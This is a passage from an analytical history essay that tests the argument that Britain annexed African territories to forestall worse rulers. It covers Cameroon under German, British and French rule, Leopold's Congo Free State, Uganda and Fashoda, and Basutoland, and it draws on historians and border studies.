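The administration broke its promises one after another. European traders paid the coumie for the last time in April 1887. In 1895 Governor Jesko von Puttkamer banned the Duala from trading in the Sanaga region, where they bought much of their produce. Anyone who broke the ban faced prison or a fine of up to 1,000 marks. Officials charged men two marks for each wife after the first, and in 1908 they replaced this tax with one on houses. On the slopes of Mount Cameroon, German planters took over village land and worked it with labourers from the interior. Many of these labourers were forced to come, and many died.

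The worst breach for the Duala came in 1910, when the German authorities drew up a plan to move them inland from the river and keep the waterfront for Europeans. The plan contradicted the treaty, the wishes that Schulze had signed and, as Bandah Panga notes, an imperial decree of 1896 that protected land Africans occupied. Rudolf Duala Manga Bell, a grandson of the king who had signed in 1884, led the resistance. He had gone to school in Germany and had generally supported the colonial government. He sent petitions and hired lawyers, and when officials ignored or rejected his arguments, he sought help from other European governments. The Germans charged him with treason and hanged him on 8 August 1914, a few days after the First World War began. British and French troops took Douala seven weeks later.

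The Duala kings would probably have lost their trading monopoly under Britain too. The nearest comparison is Jaja, the ruler of Opobo in the Niger Delta, about 150 miles up the coast, who had also grown rich as a middleman by keeping Europeans out of the inland markets. In July 1884, on the same tour that brought him to the Wouri too late, Hewett assured Jaja that the queen wanted neither his country nor his markets. Three years later a British consul invited Jaja aboard a warship for talks and deported him, because he was still blocking British traders. The Duala kings might have kept their land under Britain, since British officials in West Africa mostly avoided seizing land for settlers. But when Britain acquired the plantations on Mount Cameroon during the First World War, it did not return them to the villagers, and it later let the former German owners buy them back.

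It is plausible but not proven that Germany ruled Cameroon worse than Britain would have, and the difference may have been small. In South West Africa, now Namibia, it was enormous. Germany asked Britain in 1880 to protect German missionaries there, and according to *Europe and Africa*, the Foreign Office replied that it would not be responsible for anything outside its small enclave at Walfish Bay. Germany annexed the coast in 1884, and between 1904 and 1908 its troops committed genocide, killing more than half of the Herero and about half of the Nama by most estimates.

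### Britain and France on two sides of a border

In 1916, after the conquest of German Cameroon, Britain and France divided the territory, and France got by far the larger part. Britain governed its strip along the western edge as part of Nigeria. Both later ruled under League of Nations mandates. French Cameroon became independent in 1960, and in 1961 the southern part of the British strip voted to join it. Neighbouring villages on opposite sides of the line there had thus spent over forty years under different colonial powers before coming under the same government.

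Comparisons between whole colonies are misleading because Britain tended to acquire the richer parts of Africa, with more missions and therefore more schools. Former British colonies could be better off today even if British rule did nothing for them. The Cameroon border avoids much of this problem because the men who drew it in wartime paid little attention to who lived there. Alfred Milner, the British minister who confirmed it in 1919, said that it cut across tribal and administrative divisions and was "in every way, objectionable". If villages a few miles apart were alike in 1916, a sharp difference between them at the old border today probably has something to do with who ruled them. Economists control for geography and look for a sudden jump in wealth or schooling exactly at the line, a method called a discontinuity design.

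The political scientists Alexander Lee and Kenneth Schultz used a national household survey to compare the formerly British and French parts of Cameroon in *Comparing British and French Colonial Legacies* (2012). Rural households on the British side were wealthier, on an index of what they owned, and more of them had piped water. There was no such gap in towns or in services that the central government provides, which suggests that policy after independence mattered too. In the raw survey data, 40.6% of rural people in the two formerly British regions had access to piped water, against 22.2% in the two neighbouring regions on the French side. Those figures are averages for whole regions, so they include differences that have nothing to do with the border.

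New York University's Development Research Institute reported an early draft of Lee and Schultz's paper under the headline *It really was better to be British than French* (2010). Lee and Schultz were more cautious. They thought that villages on the British side had benefited from the absence of forced labour and from indirect rule, the British practice of governing through local chiefs and councils, but they said that their ability to identify the cause was limited. Letsa and Wilfahrt (2020), in *The Mechanisms of Direct and Indirect Rule*, used opinion surveys to study the same border. They found that people on the British side are more likely to act together locally and to regard their local institutions as legitimate. They found mixed evidence that British rule had left stronger chiefs.

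Dupraz (2017), in *French and British Colonial Legacies in Education*, casts doubt on the result on wealth, using census records that show both where people were born and where they live. Within 25 kilometres of the border, households living on the British side scored higher on a wealth index, at 0.20 against −0.04. But when he grouped heads of household by birthplace, the British advantage disappeared, with 0.23 for those born on the British side and 0.30 for those born on the French side. About half of those born on the French side had moved away from their home district, compared with a third on the British side. Cameroon's two big cities, Douala and Yaoundé, are both in the French part, and the people who left for them seem to have been the better-off ones. A survey that counts only those who stayed therefore understates the wealth of people born on the French side. This doesn't undermine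 the finding on piped water, because a village's water supply stays in place when people leave.

Dupraz's own subject was schooling, and there he did find a British advantage, though it came and went. He used the 1976 census to follow men of different ages:

| When the men were of school age | Difference at the border |
|---|---|
| 1920s and 1930s | British side about 10 percentage points more likely to attend school, and 7 points more likely to finish primary school |
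| 1950s | French side 4 points more likely to finish primary school |

In the 1950s the French had begun to spend heavily on education, hoping to hold on to their empire. The British lead then returned. Among people born in the 1970s within 25 kilometres of the border, 20% on the British side had finished secondary school, against 14% on the French side. Dupraz puts the gap at 9 percentage points after controlling for location. He attributes it to the French practice of making weak pupils repeat a year, which discourages them until they drop out. According to *French and British Colonial Legacies in Education*, the African Economic History Network's account of the same research, repetition rates are 20 percentage points higher in the French-speaking schools, although pupils there read and write equally well. In *Colonial origins and quality of education evidence from Cameroon*, Bekkouche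 and Dupraz found that pupils in the French-speaking schools did better in mathematics.

France would have looked like the worse coloniser on school attendance in 1935, but Britain would have looked worse on primary schooling twenty years later. A government that claims its rival would rule worse has to predict how that rival will behave for decades, and the rival may change its policy, as France did.

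Schooling and household goods are also a narrow way to judge a government. The French made men work ten days a year on public works and conscripted labourers to build the railway between Douala and Yaoundé in harsh conditions. Dupraz reports no evidence of forced labour on the British side. From 1955 France fought an independence movement, the Union des Populations du Cameroun, largely in the districts close to the border. Estimates of the dead are very controversial. Those that Dupraz considers most reasonable run from 100,000 to 200,000, including the years after independence, when the new government continued the war with French help. The 1976 census and surveys of household wealth do not record these deaths. If they are taken into account, the case that France was the worse ruler of Cameroon is much stronger than the border studies alone make it.

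People near the border could also compare the two governments. Plantations on the British side attracted many workers from French Cameroon, and avoiding forced labour may have been one reason they came. Yet few people moved permanently. In nearly every age group in the 1976 census, fewer than 4% of the people born near the border on the French side had settled on the British side. Either the difference between the governments was too small to make most people leave their land, or leaving was too difficult.

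The studies cannot answer the question that mattered in 1884, because they compare British rule with French and the Duala came under German rule. The only direct comparison with German rule is on labour. The Germans had demanded 30 days a year, which Britain and France both abolished, though the French soon brought back a requirement of ten days. The studies also don't compare colonial rule with independence. Letsa and Wilfahrt stress that both British and French rule did economic, political and social harm across the continent. The partition itself also did harm. In the formerly British part, which was supposed to have had the better coloniser, English speakers who felt neglected by a mainly French-speaking state began protests in 2016 that turned into a war.

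### How Leopold got the Congo

Britain intended to rule Cameroon, but in the Congo basin it wanted only to keep trading freely, and it judged each possible ruler by whether that ruler would let it do so.

Leopold had wanted a colony since about 1860, but neither the Belgian government nor Belgian business shared his enthusiasm. In 1876 he held a geographical conference in Brussels and founded a charitable association to open Central Africa to trade and suppress the slave trade. He then hired Henry Morton Stanley, who had just followed the Congo river to the sea. Between 1879 and 1884 Stanley and his men set up about 35 posts and collected more than 400 treaties, in which over 2,000 African leaders ceded their sovereignty in return for protection. The treaties were with a new body, the International Association of the Congo. Foeken explains that only the king was behind this body, and that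 he chose its name because it resembled that of the 1876 association.

His competitor was Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, an Italian-born French naval officer. Brazza had made treaties of his own with the Makoko, the king of the Bateke, and claimed land on the north bank for France. The French parliament ratified the treaties in November 1882. This alarmed the British, because France put up tariffs around its colonies and Britain's trade in the region depended on there being none.

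The Foreign Office turned to Portugal, which claimed the mouth of the Congo because a Portuguese explorer had found it in 1482. Britain had rejected the claim for decades, partly because Portugal would not suppress the slave trade overseas. But on 26 February 1884 Britain signed a treaty that recognised Portuguese rule on both banks of the lower river, in exchange for generous terms on trade and navigation. The people who lived there had no say. Britain was choosing for them a government it had itself accused of tolerating the slave trade, because the alternative was a government with high tariffs.

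Almost everybody objected to the treaty. Portuguese patriots thought its conditions were humiliating. British chambers of commerce, churches and humanitarian groups disliked Portuguese protectionism and the corruption of Portuguese officials. France had its own plans for the area. On 7 June Bismarck told London that the treaty was unacceptable to Germany, and the British government abandoned it.

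Leopold had meanwhile sought recognition, starting with the United States, which had the least at stake. It recognised his association's flag on 22 April 1884, after his envoy had misled the American government about what the association was. A British official called the recognition "a great act of folly". On 23 April France agreed to respect Leopold's stations, and in return he promised it the first chance to buy his territory if he ever had to give it up.

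Most governments expected Leopold's venture to fail, and under that clause the whole basin might then go to France. Anyone who feared France therefore had a reason to keep him in business. The Foreign Office called the clause "a shabby and mischievous trick", but Britain and Germany both acted as he had hoped. Bismarck recognised the association in November 1884, with enormous borders. Leopold had promised free trade to all nations, and Bismarck preferred him to protectionists such as France or Portugal. The French prime minister, Jules Ferry, was also content, because he reckoned that a state without customs revenue would soon go bankrupt and France could then buy it. Britain followed on 16 December, although some of its own officials strongly opposed the decision.

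By then the Berlin Conference was under way. It had grown out of the quarrel over the Portuguese treaty, and its formal agenda covered free trade on the Congo, navigation on the Congo and the Niger, the slave trade, and a rule for future claims on the African coast. The agenda left out territory at Ferry's request, so the delegates settled the borders of the Congo in private between sessions. By the time Bismarck read out the final act on 26 February 1885, every participating state except Turkey had recognised Leopold's association, which soon became the Congo Free State.

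The conference may also have set off a rush for the rest of Africa, but this is less clear than popular accounts suggest. Its rule on claims applied only to new coastal possessions, and Foeken observes that the partition came to a relative standstill after 1885 and resumed about five years later. That delay makes it harder to blame the rule for the later scramble.

### The Congo Free State

Ferry was right that the new state would run short of money, since the Berlin act barred import duties, but Leopold did not sell. In the early 1890s he declared that the rubber and ivory on most of the land belonged to the state or to companies that shared their profits with it, and he made the inhabitants collect them as a tax. When villages fell short, soldiers and company guards took hostages, burned houses, and flogged and shot people. Officers wanted proof that their men had not wasted cartridges,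 so soldiers brought back severed hands, some cut from living people. Leopold wanted to get rich from the Congo in any case, so the ban on import duties was not the only cause of this. But the ban, which had made him acceptable to Britain and Germany, also took away the usual source of colonial revenue, and he replaced it with forced labour.

Missionaries reported the killings during the 1890s. In 1903 the British government sent its consul, Roger Casement, up the river to investigate, and it published his report in early 1904. He recorded villagers' accounts of hostage-taking, murder and mutilation. Casement had known the region before the rubber tax, and he remembered about 5,000 people living in the riverside town of Lukolela in 1887. By 1903 it had fewer than 600. The people there blamed sleeping sickness and lack of food as well as the demands of officials. These causes are hard to separate,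 because people who had fled into the forest or spent their days looking for rubber could not grow food and were more likely to fall ill.

The best-known estimate of the death toll in the Congo Free State is about ten million, based on the assumption that the population halved between about 1880 and 1920. Nobody counted the population before Leopold's rule, and the colony first attempted a proper count in the 1920s, so every estimate depends on a guess at the starting population. Some demographers put the population loss much lower, between one and five million, and part of any loss consists of children who were never born. Even the lowest estimate would make the Free State one of the deadliest governments in colonial Africa.

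None of the powers had expected this. They had spent two years worrying about France and Portugal, and had accepted Leopold because he seemed harmless. He was no threat to them, since he had no navy and few troops and had promised low tariffs. But the people of the Congo had no parliament or electorate to appeal to, and Leopold answered to nobody in Belgium for his rule there. A weak ruler with no one to restrain him was more dangerous to the Congolese than a great power might have been. People who apply the worse-ruler premise usually compare themselves, or their favoured candidate, with the one rival they fear, when they should consider everyone who might end up in charge. In the earlier inequality, R ought to be an average over all of these possible rulers, weighted by how likely each one is.

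France would probably have ruled the Congo better than Leopold did, though its record next door is not encouraging. In 1899 the French government divided most of its Congo colony among some forty concession companies, copying Leopold because his system was so profitable. Like his regime, the companies took hostages and forced people to gather rubber. In 1905 the government sent Brazza back to investigate, then suppressed the findings. Portugal also used forced labour, shipping workers from Angola to the cocoa islands of São Tomé. If France had bought out Leopold in 1885, it would have had no profitable example to copy, and French newspapers and deputies could have questioned ministers about abuses. These are reasons to think that fewer people would have died, but not that France would have governed them well.

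Belgium had never wanted the Congo, but Casement's report and a campaign led by the British journalist E. D. Morel made Leopold's Free State an embarrassment to the country. In November 1908 the Belgian parliament annexed the colony, ending the king's rule. Forced labour continued under Belgian rule, but the worst of the killing stopped. Britain refused to recognise the annexation until 1913, when it accepted that reforms were taking hold. It could also have withheld recognition in December 1884, but had used that power to get free trade.

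## Uganda and the upper Nile, 1890–1898: keeping France away from Egypt

Britain took Uganda in 1894 to protect a canal about 2,000 miles to the north. Each step in the reasoning was plausible by itself.

The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, was the shortest sea route from Britain to India. In 1882 British troops occupied Egypt to defeat a nationalist movement that ministers thought might endanger the canal. They called the occupation temporary. Egypt depended on the Nile. Its most valuable crop, cotton, needed watering in spring and summer, when the river was lowest. Nearly 90% of the water that reached Egypt over a year came from Ethiopia, but in summer about 80% came down the White Nile from the lakes of central Africa, according to Tvedt (2010), in *Water*. A hostile power on the White Nile might therefore ruin the cotton crop and make Egypt ungovernable. Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for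 Britain, wrote in 1890 that any "civilized Power" holding the river at Khartoum would really dominate Egypt. The White Nile leaves Lake Victoria through what is now Uganda, so Britain needed Uganda too, along with the Sudan, which lies between Uganda and Egypt.

Cromer used "civilized" to mean European. The Mahdists, an Islamic movement that had driven the Egyptians out of the Sudan, had held Khartoum since 1885 but had no means of damming a river.

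Every new possession had a border of its own to worry about:

| Britain's move | What Britain wanted to protect | Who lay beyond the new border |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied Egypt, 1882 | The Suez Canal | The Mahdists |
| Took Uganda, 1894 | The source of the White Nile | The kingdom of Bunyoro, King Leopold's Congo and, further off, the French |
| Took the land between Uganda and the coast, 1895 | The route to Uganda | Ethiopia and the Italians in Somaliland |
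| Conquered the Sudan, 1896–98 | The Nile between Uganda and Egypt | The French and Ethiopia |

According to Hansard, Henry Labouchere, a radical Liberal member of parliament, complained in March 1893 that people were using Britain's presence in Egypt as an argument for taking Uganda, and would then use Uganda as an argument for staying in Egypt for ever.

### A bankrupt company and a divided cabinet

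Germany gave up its claims to Uganda in 1890, in an agreement with Britain that also gave Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland. Uganda was now in the British sphere of influence, but the agreement did not bind France. The British government left the work and expense to the Imperial British East Africa Company, which had held a royal charter since 1888. Its agent, Captain Frederick Lugard, reached the kingdom of Buganda in December 1890. Protestants converted by British missionaries were competing there with Catholics converted by French missionaries for power at the court of King Mwanga. When the two parties fought in January 1892, Lugard made sure the Protestants won.

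The company could not afford any of this. It announced in August 1891 that it would leave Uganda, and stayed another year only because missionary supporters helped to raise £15,000 (Wang, 2005, *Proclaiming a Protectorate over Uganda*). It spent that year trying to persuade the government to take the country over. Lugard came home in October 1892 and toured England and Scotland making the same case. Missionary societies predicted a massacre of Christians if the British left, and anti-slavery campaigners predicted that the slave trade would return. Labouchere thought the speakers' language was about as florid as an auctioneer's advertisement for an estate.

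The company wanted compensation, and in 1895 the government proposed to pay it £50,000. Lugard had his reputation to defend, because the French accused him of atrocities against the Catholics. He was also fairly open about the national interest, writing in *The Rise of Our East African Empire* (1893) that Britain had taken on East Africa "for our advantage" and not from duty alone.

A Liberal government had come to power in August 1892, and most of the cabinet did not want Uganda. The prime minister, William Gladstone, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir William Harcourt, were ready to let the company withdraw. Lord Rosebery, the Foreign Secretary, told them Britain would then lose control of the Nile at once. Harcourt warned him against creating "another India in Africa". He also saw that Rosebery's plan would make it much harder to leave Egypt, which the Liberals had promised to do.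 But the government could hardly survive without Rosebery, who hinted that he would resign. His colleagues agreed to pay the company to stay for three more months, until the end of March 1893.

Harcourt had asked for a report from "some impartial and capable person on the spot". In November the cabinet chose Sir Gerald Portal, the British consul-general at Zanzibar. Portal was capable, but he had already declared himself against leaving Uganda, and he remarked before setting out that he could just as well write his report in Zanzibar. Rosebery told him in private letters what to recommend. On 4 November, three days before the cabinet agreed to send a commissioner, Rosebery wrote to Portal about Uganda's future administration and the possibility of buying out the company, according to the Bodleian Libraries' catalogue entry for *Letter from Lord Rosebery to Portal marked 'Secret', 4 Nov 1892*.

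### "Pegging out claims for the future"

Rosebery made his case in public on 1 March 1893, at a dinner of the Royal Colonial Institute in London. He told critics who thought the empire was already large enough that they would be right if the world were elastic, but it was not, and Britain was now "pegging out claims for the future", as miners do. He argued that Britain had to consider what it would want later and which countries "must be developed, either by ourselves or some other nation". It also had a duty, he said, to see that the world received an Anglo-Saxon character, "and not another".

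Rosebery made the forestalling argument without naming a particular rival. McIlwraith in Queensland had named a German ship, which Derby could ask about, but Rosebery referred only to "some other nation" at some later date, so nobody could check whether it was coming. The same argument could be made about any unclaimed land. Labouchere asked whether Britain was to go to great expense so that posterity could visit places where Europeans could not live because of the climate.

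In the same speech Rosebery joked about the trouble this policy caused him. He said he had twenty frontier disputes under way, and that when someone produced a proper chart, the disputed places were usually not on it. The Spectator found the speech "at once amusing and wise".

Portal reached Uganda that month, raised the British flag on 1 April and signed a provisional agreement with Mwanga in May. He stayed for about two months and left an officer in charge. His report called a protectorate "the simplest course". The government published the report in April 1894. By then Portal had died of a disease he caught on the mission, and Rosebery had replaced Gladstone as prime minister. Harcourt had to announce the protectorate to the House of Commons himself. *Latest*, a cable from London in the Evening Post, reports that he told members the protectorate was essential to the best interests of the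 empire.

The claim that a rival would take Uganda itself if Britain left was weak. Germany had renounced Uganda in the 1890 agreement. France, the rival Rosebery feared, had promised not to move in if Britain left, and Wang's source for this is a dispatch that Rosebery himself wrote on 8 October 1892. Wang concludes that there was no risk of a conflicting claim from any other power. The French promise might not have lasted, and Germany might have thought itself free of the agreement once the British had gone. But Rosebery doesn't seem to have tried very hard to find out, and he arranged in advance what the commissioner he sent would report.

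### The French on the upper Nile

France did reach the Nile, but more than 600 miles north of Lake Victoria. According to Field's 1960 essay *Fashoda Through French Eyes*, the published French documents show a consistent policy from 1893 onwards. That year Théophile Delcassé, the minister responsible for colonies, asked the explorer Monteil to establish a French post near Fashoda, an old fort on the White Nile. Posts belonging to Leopold's Congo Free State blocked the way. In May 1894 Britain tried to block the French permanently by granting Leopold the left bank of the river as far as Fashoda. France and Germany protested, the arrangement collapsed, and in August Leopold withdrew his posts and let the French through.

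That October a British negotiator proposed that each side stay where it was. Delcassé objected that a new French mission under Victor Liotard would reach the Nile before Colonel Colvile's British expedition, which was starting from Uganda. So the British presence in Uganda, which was meant to keep France off the Nile, had given France a reason to hurry. France already had the idea of going there, since Monteil's orders were older than the protectorate.

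Liotard made slow progress. On 28 March 1895 Sir Edward Grey, a junior minister, told the Commons that Britain would regard a French expedition to the upper Nile as "an unfriendly act". Later that year Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand proposed another expedition, and the French government approved it on 30 November. Britain began its invasion of the Sudan the following March, partly in response to French plans and partly to help Italy, which had just lost a battle to Ethiopia at Adowa. Hanotaux, the French foreign minister for much of this period, later maintained that Marchand's mission had been a reply to the British advance, but Field shows from the dates that it cannot have been.

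The rival premise was therefore true of the upper Nile, but France might not have gone there if Britain had not been in Egypt. Monteil argued in 1894 that a French move on the upper Nile should force the British out of lower Egypt. Marchand wanted to make Britain discuss the Sudan at a European conference, which might also lead to the British leaving Egypt. Fashoda was worth very little in itself. According to Library of Congress (2020), the French also feared a permanent British move into the Sudan, so they too were trying to get in first.

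Roberts (2020), in *The Comité de l'Afrique française, the Chad Plan, and the Origins of Fashoda*, argues instead that the policy began with French businessmen with interests in the Congo, who promoted it mainly to benefit Leopold and his friends in France. If so, French expeditions would probably have pushed east from the Congo in search of trade even without the quarrel over Egypt. It is much harder to see why a French government would have risked a war for Fashoda without that quarrel.

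Leaving Egypt was thus the obvious milder step, and Britain had tried it. In 1887 it signed a convention with the Ottoman sultan, Egypt's nominal ruler, promising to withdraw within three years but keeping a right to return. France and Russia objected to that right and persuaded the sultan not to ratify. By the 1890s Cromer's reforms were going well and few British officials still wanted to leave. Britain and France could also have divided the upper Nile. In April 1895 the British Foreign Secretary, Lord Kimberley, hinted at sharing the Bahr el Ghazal, the region west of the river, and in July 1898 Delcassé outlined a partition that would have left Khartoum to Britain.

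Marchand reached Fashoda on 10 July 1898, after a two-year journey, with about 120 Senegalese soldiers. General Herbert Kitchener defeated the Mahdists at Omdurman, outside Khartoum, on 2 September, then steamed upriver with a much larger force and met Marchand on 19 September. The two officers were polite and left the matter to their governments. The British made naval preparations. France had the weaker fleet, and its ally Russia showed little interest. On 3 November France ordered Marchand to leave, and in March 1899 it gave up its claims on the upper Nile.

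Kitchener's army did keep France out of the upper Nile, so the premise that a British presence would prevent French control held in the end. Uganda had contributed little to this, because the army came from Egypt.

### Could anyone have dammed the Nile?

In January 1893 the French engineer Victor Prompt lectured on building a dam on the White Nile near Fashoda. He suggested that whoever controlled the dam could halve Egypt's summer water, or release the whole reservoir at once and flood the country. The historian William Langer, whom Field quotes, called the theory "sound in most respects" and said it became a nightmare to the English.

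According to Tvedt, William Willcocks, one of the leading British irrigation engineers in Egypt, dismissed Prompt as a railway man with a layman's understanding of the river. South of Fashoda the White Nile spreads into vast swamps, where much of its water evaporates. A dam would also have needed stone, machinery and thousands of workers in a place that had taken Marchand two years to reach. Britain did not finish its first dam at Aswan until 1902, even though it was building inside Egypt and had the Egyptian state at its disposal.

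A better test came in 1956, when Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain still ruled Uganda and had just built a dam at the outlet of Lake Victoria, so it held the position it had once feared France would take. The Foreign Office looked into diverting the Nile to put pressure on Egypt. The British irrigation adviser to the Sudanese government replied that no diversion would noticeably affect Egypt within 15 or 20 years. If that was true with the machinery of the 1950s, a French garrison in the 1890s could not have been an immediate danger to Egypt's water. It might still have become one over several decades, and a French post on the river would have been a diplomatic nuisance from the start.

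British engineers took the idea of damming the upper Nile seriously because they wanted to build dams there themselves. They needed more summer water for Egyptian cotton than the Aswan reservoir could hold, and by 1894 they were discussing dam sites in the Sudan and reservoirs in the central African lakes. Tvedt argues that the conquest of the Sudan was therefore a far-sighted plan to develop and control the river. In his view, the French threat was useful to the planners because it won over British opinion and helped persuade Egyptians to pay for the war.

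### Historians on whether the fear was sincere

Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher gave the best-known defence of the ministers' sincerity in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961). They studied the "official mind", their term for the assumptions that ministers and senior officials shared, and concluded that Britain did not particularly want tropical Africa but took the Nile valley because it feared that a rival there could force Britain out of Suez. More broadly, they argued that fears for the empire's security explained more of Britain's part in the partition of Africa than trade did.

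The private papers support Robinson and Gallagher in one respect: Rosebery and Cromer wrote about the danger to the Nile in confidential letters as well as in public, so they probably believed in it. But Tvedt's evidence about the dams makes the British look much less reluctant. Koponen (1993), in *The Partition of Africa*, also objects that strategy is a means to something else, and that Britain guarded the route to India largely because India mattered so much to the British economy. Robinson and Gallagher admitted that ministers left many things out of their papers because they were "too well understood between colleagues".

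The English economist J. A. Hobson had given a much less flattering explanation in *Imperialism* (1902). He thought incomes in Britain were so unequal that the rich saved more than they could profitably invest at home. They looked for places to invest abroad and wanted the state to seize and protect those places at the taxpayer's expense. Soldiers, missionaries and patriots supplied the enthusiasm, and financiers directed it. On this account, a minister could sincerely worry about the French while serving the financiers' interests.

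The East Africa Company's campaign looks like a small example of what Hobson described, since the company had made a poor investment and wanted the public to take it over. Yet the company was nearly bankrupt because investors would not put money into Uganda, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large amounts of capital needed outlets in Africa. Koponen quotes Percy Anderson of the Foreign Office complaining in 1885 that his department had "to stir Manchester up to look after its interests". Koponen also notes that Hobson was mainly trying to explain the expansion of the 1890s and later, so the earlier partition is not a fair test of his theory, although Uganda falls within his period.

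P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins, writing in the 1980s and 1990s, shifted the debate to the first step, the occupation of Egypt in 1882. They held that British policy reflected the outlook of "gentlemanly capitalists", the bankers and investors of the City of London, who came from the same schools and families as the ministers. Hopkins argued that the canal was not in serious danger in 1882, but that British investments in Egypt were. Egypt then owed £100 million and paid about £5 million a year on the debt, much of it to Britain. Gladstone, who ordered the occupation, had more than a third of his portfolio in Egyptian bonds. If Cain and Hopkins are right, ministers may have sincerely feared for Egypt without distinguishing Britain's safety from the safety of their friends' investments or their own. The case for everything Britain later took to protect the canal would then rest on a danger that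 ministers had exaggerated in 1882.

Other historians argue that political and economic changes inside African states decided where and when Europeans moved in. Reid, in *Africa's revolutionary nineteenth century and the idea of the 'scramble'*, describes a continent already transforming itself, in which Africans and Europeans each tried to use the other. Buganda fits this account well. Its Protestant chiefs needed an ally against the Catholics and the neighbouring kingdom of Bunyoro, and Lugard had soldiers and machine guns. It hardly mattered to these chiefs whether Rosebery's fear of France was genuine. Koponen objects that such accounts cannot explain why European governments suddenly became interested in the African interior after ignoring it for so long, and that some of these accounts end up excusing Europe.

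Robinson and Gallagher's explanation describes Rosebery's state of mind better than the others do. It explains his behaviour less well, because someone who really fears a rival normally wants an honest report on that rival.

### What it cost the people of the Nile

At Omdurman, Kitchener's artillery and machine guns killed about 11,000 Mahdists in one morning, while 48 of his own men died. His troops killed many wounded Mahdists, and Winston Churchill, who fought in the battle, privately blamed Kitchener for this. Thousands more Sudanese had died in earlier battles in the campaign. Egypt provided most of the soldiers and much of the money, although its people had no say in the war.

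British officials justified the conquest by pointing to the cruelty of Mahdist rule. They claimed that the population of the Sudan had fallen from more than eight million to less than two million since the early 1880s. War and the famine of 1888–89 had certainly killed a great many people, but nobody had counted the population at either date, and the officials had good reason to exaggerate the fall. In the south, British rule brought decades of further fighting. Tvedt describes how Sir William Garstin, the chief British water planner, drew a canal straight across the southern swamps "as if there were no people living in the area".

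Bunyoro suffered most when Britain took Uganda. Colvile invaded it at the end of 1893 with Sudanese troops and a large army from Buganda, because its king, Kabarega, resisted British control. Bunyoro lay outside the protectorate that Britain proclaimed the next year, and the government had instructed Colvile not to call Kabarega a British subject, according to Hansard. The war lasted more than five years. The invaders burned villages and food stores, and hunger and disease followed. There is no reliable count of the dead. Mwanga, whose agreement with Portal was the legal basis of the protectorate, rebelled against it in 1897 and later joined Kabarega. The British captured both kings in 1899 and exiled them to the Seychelles. By then they had rewarded Buganda with a large part of Bunyoro's territory, and two of the lost counties returned to Bunyoro only after their people voted for it in 1964.

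## Basutoland and Bechuanaland, 1868–1966: protection from the Boer republics and Rhodes's company

When Britain annexed Basutoland, now Lesotho, in March 1868, the Orange Free State's intentions were already clear. It was at war with the Basotho, whom the British called Basutos, and had taken most of their arable land. Boers, Dutch-speaking farmers who had moved inland from the British-ruled Cape Colony, had founded the Free State and its northern neighbour, the Transvaal. To the north-west, in what is now Botswana, Tswana kingdoms faced the Transvaal and later Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company. Leaders in both places asked for British rule because they feared something worse, and they were mostly right.

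### Moshoeshoe's appeal

Moshoeshoe founded the Basotho kingdom in about 1824 and defended it from a mountain fortress, Thaba Bosiu. For 25 years he tried measures short of British annexation. In 1843 he signed a treaty with the governor of the Cape that marked out his territory, but Boers settled inside it and began to treat the land as their own. Moshoeshoe complained in his *Letter to Sir George Grey, 1858* that a British official had pressed him to sign away some of the land.

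Britain was partly to blame for the Basotho's loss of land to the Free State. It proclaimed sovereignty over the region in 1848 and gave it up six years later. *The Basutos* (Lagden, 1909), a history by a former head of the colonial administration there, records that Britain left the Free State fully independent without settling any boundary. The Free State attacked the Basotho in 1858, did badly and had to ask for peace. In 1864 the Cape's governor, Sir Philip Wodehouse, drew a boundary that favoured the Boers. Two more wars followed, in which the Basotho lost a great deal of land. Eldredge's *Power in Colonial Africa* describes Moshoeshoe's request for British protection as a choice of "the lesser of two evils", since the alternative was to lose everything to the Free State.

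On 20 March 1868 a minister, Charles Adderley, told the Commons that the government had authorised talks on joining Basutoland to the colony of Natal, at the repeated request of the Basotho, provided they paid enough tax to cover the expense. According to Hansard, the main aim was to fix the boundary and so end the wars, but the union would also connect Natal to the other British possessions. Wodehouse had already proclaimed Basutoland British territory eight days earlier, without waiting for Natal, but Adderley told the House that Britain had not extended its protection to the country. In May, Hansard records, Adderley still had no explanation from Wodehouse, but supposed that the Boers' "invasion and devastation of Basuto-land" had made him act sooner.

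In the earlier inequality, p was close to 1, so annexation only had to be less harmful than conquest by the Free State. The prevention premise also held, since the Boers took no more land across the border that Wodehouse agreed with the Free State in 1869. However, he let them keep the fertile country they had conquered west of the Caledon river.

The last-resort premise is harder to judge. Treaties and arbitration had failed. In 1854 Britain had guaranteed the Boers the freedom to buy ammunition in the British colonies, so it could not cut off the Free State's supply without breaking its word. But it could have declared a protectorate instead of annexing the country. Eldredge writes that Moshoeshoe had hoped for protection without giving up his sovereignty, whereas Wodehouse's proclamation made the Basotho British subjects "for all intents and purposes". When a member of parliament asked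 in 1937 about the terms of the bargain, a minister answered that the annexation had been unconditional (Hansard 1937).

### The Cape Colony and the Gun War

Moshoeshoe died in 1870. The next year Britain handed Basutoland to the Cape Colony, whose white settlers were about to get their own government, although the original arrangement had been to keep the two territories apart. Ten years later, when the Basotho were at war with the Cape, Hansard reports that the Colonial Secretary admitted in a despatch that the way they had come under the Crown gave Britain "a special responsibility for their welfare".

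Cape magistrates took over powers from the chiefs, including the right to judge disputes and allocate land. Moorosi, a chief in the southern district of Quthing, rebelled in 1879, and the main Basotho chiefs sent men to help suppress him. The Cape government, the Basotho's protector, still decided to confiscate Quthing and sell it to white farmers, taking Basotho land as the Free State had done. It also planned to double the hut tax, take £12,500 from Basutoland for its own expenses, and disarm the Basotho, including those who had just fought on its side. Charles Griffith, its chief official in the country, warned his superiors that the Basotho would see the loss of Quthing as "the thin end of the wedge".

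The Gun War began in September 1880. Moshoeshoe's heir, Letsie, professed loyalty and sent in a few guns, but his own son's men seized them on the way. Griffith thought Letsie was weak. Basotho oral traditions hold that the chiefs planned all of this so that some of them would be on the winning side, whichever it was, and the nation would keep its land. Eldredge finds this convincing because descendants of loyalists and of rebels independently told her the same story. Griffith's letters are consistent with it but don't prove who planned the seizure.

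The rebels did not reject the Crown. Lerotholi, Letsie's heir, said his gun belonged to the Queen and he would follow her about with it. According to Hansard, the rebels petitioned early in 1881 to negotiate with the Queen's representatives instead of the Cape ministry. The Cape could not defeat them. It agreed to an armistice, failed for two years to restore its authority, and then decided to withdraw.

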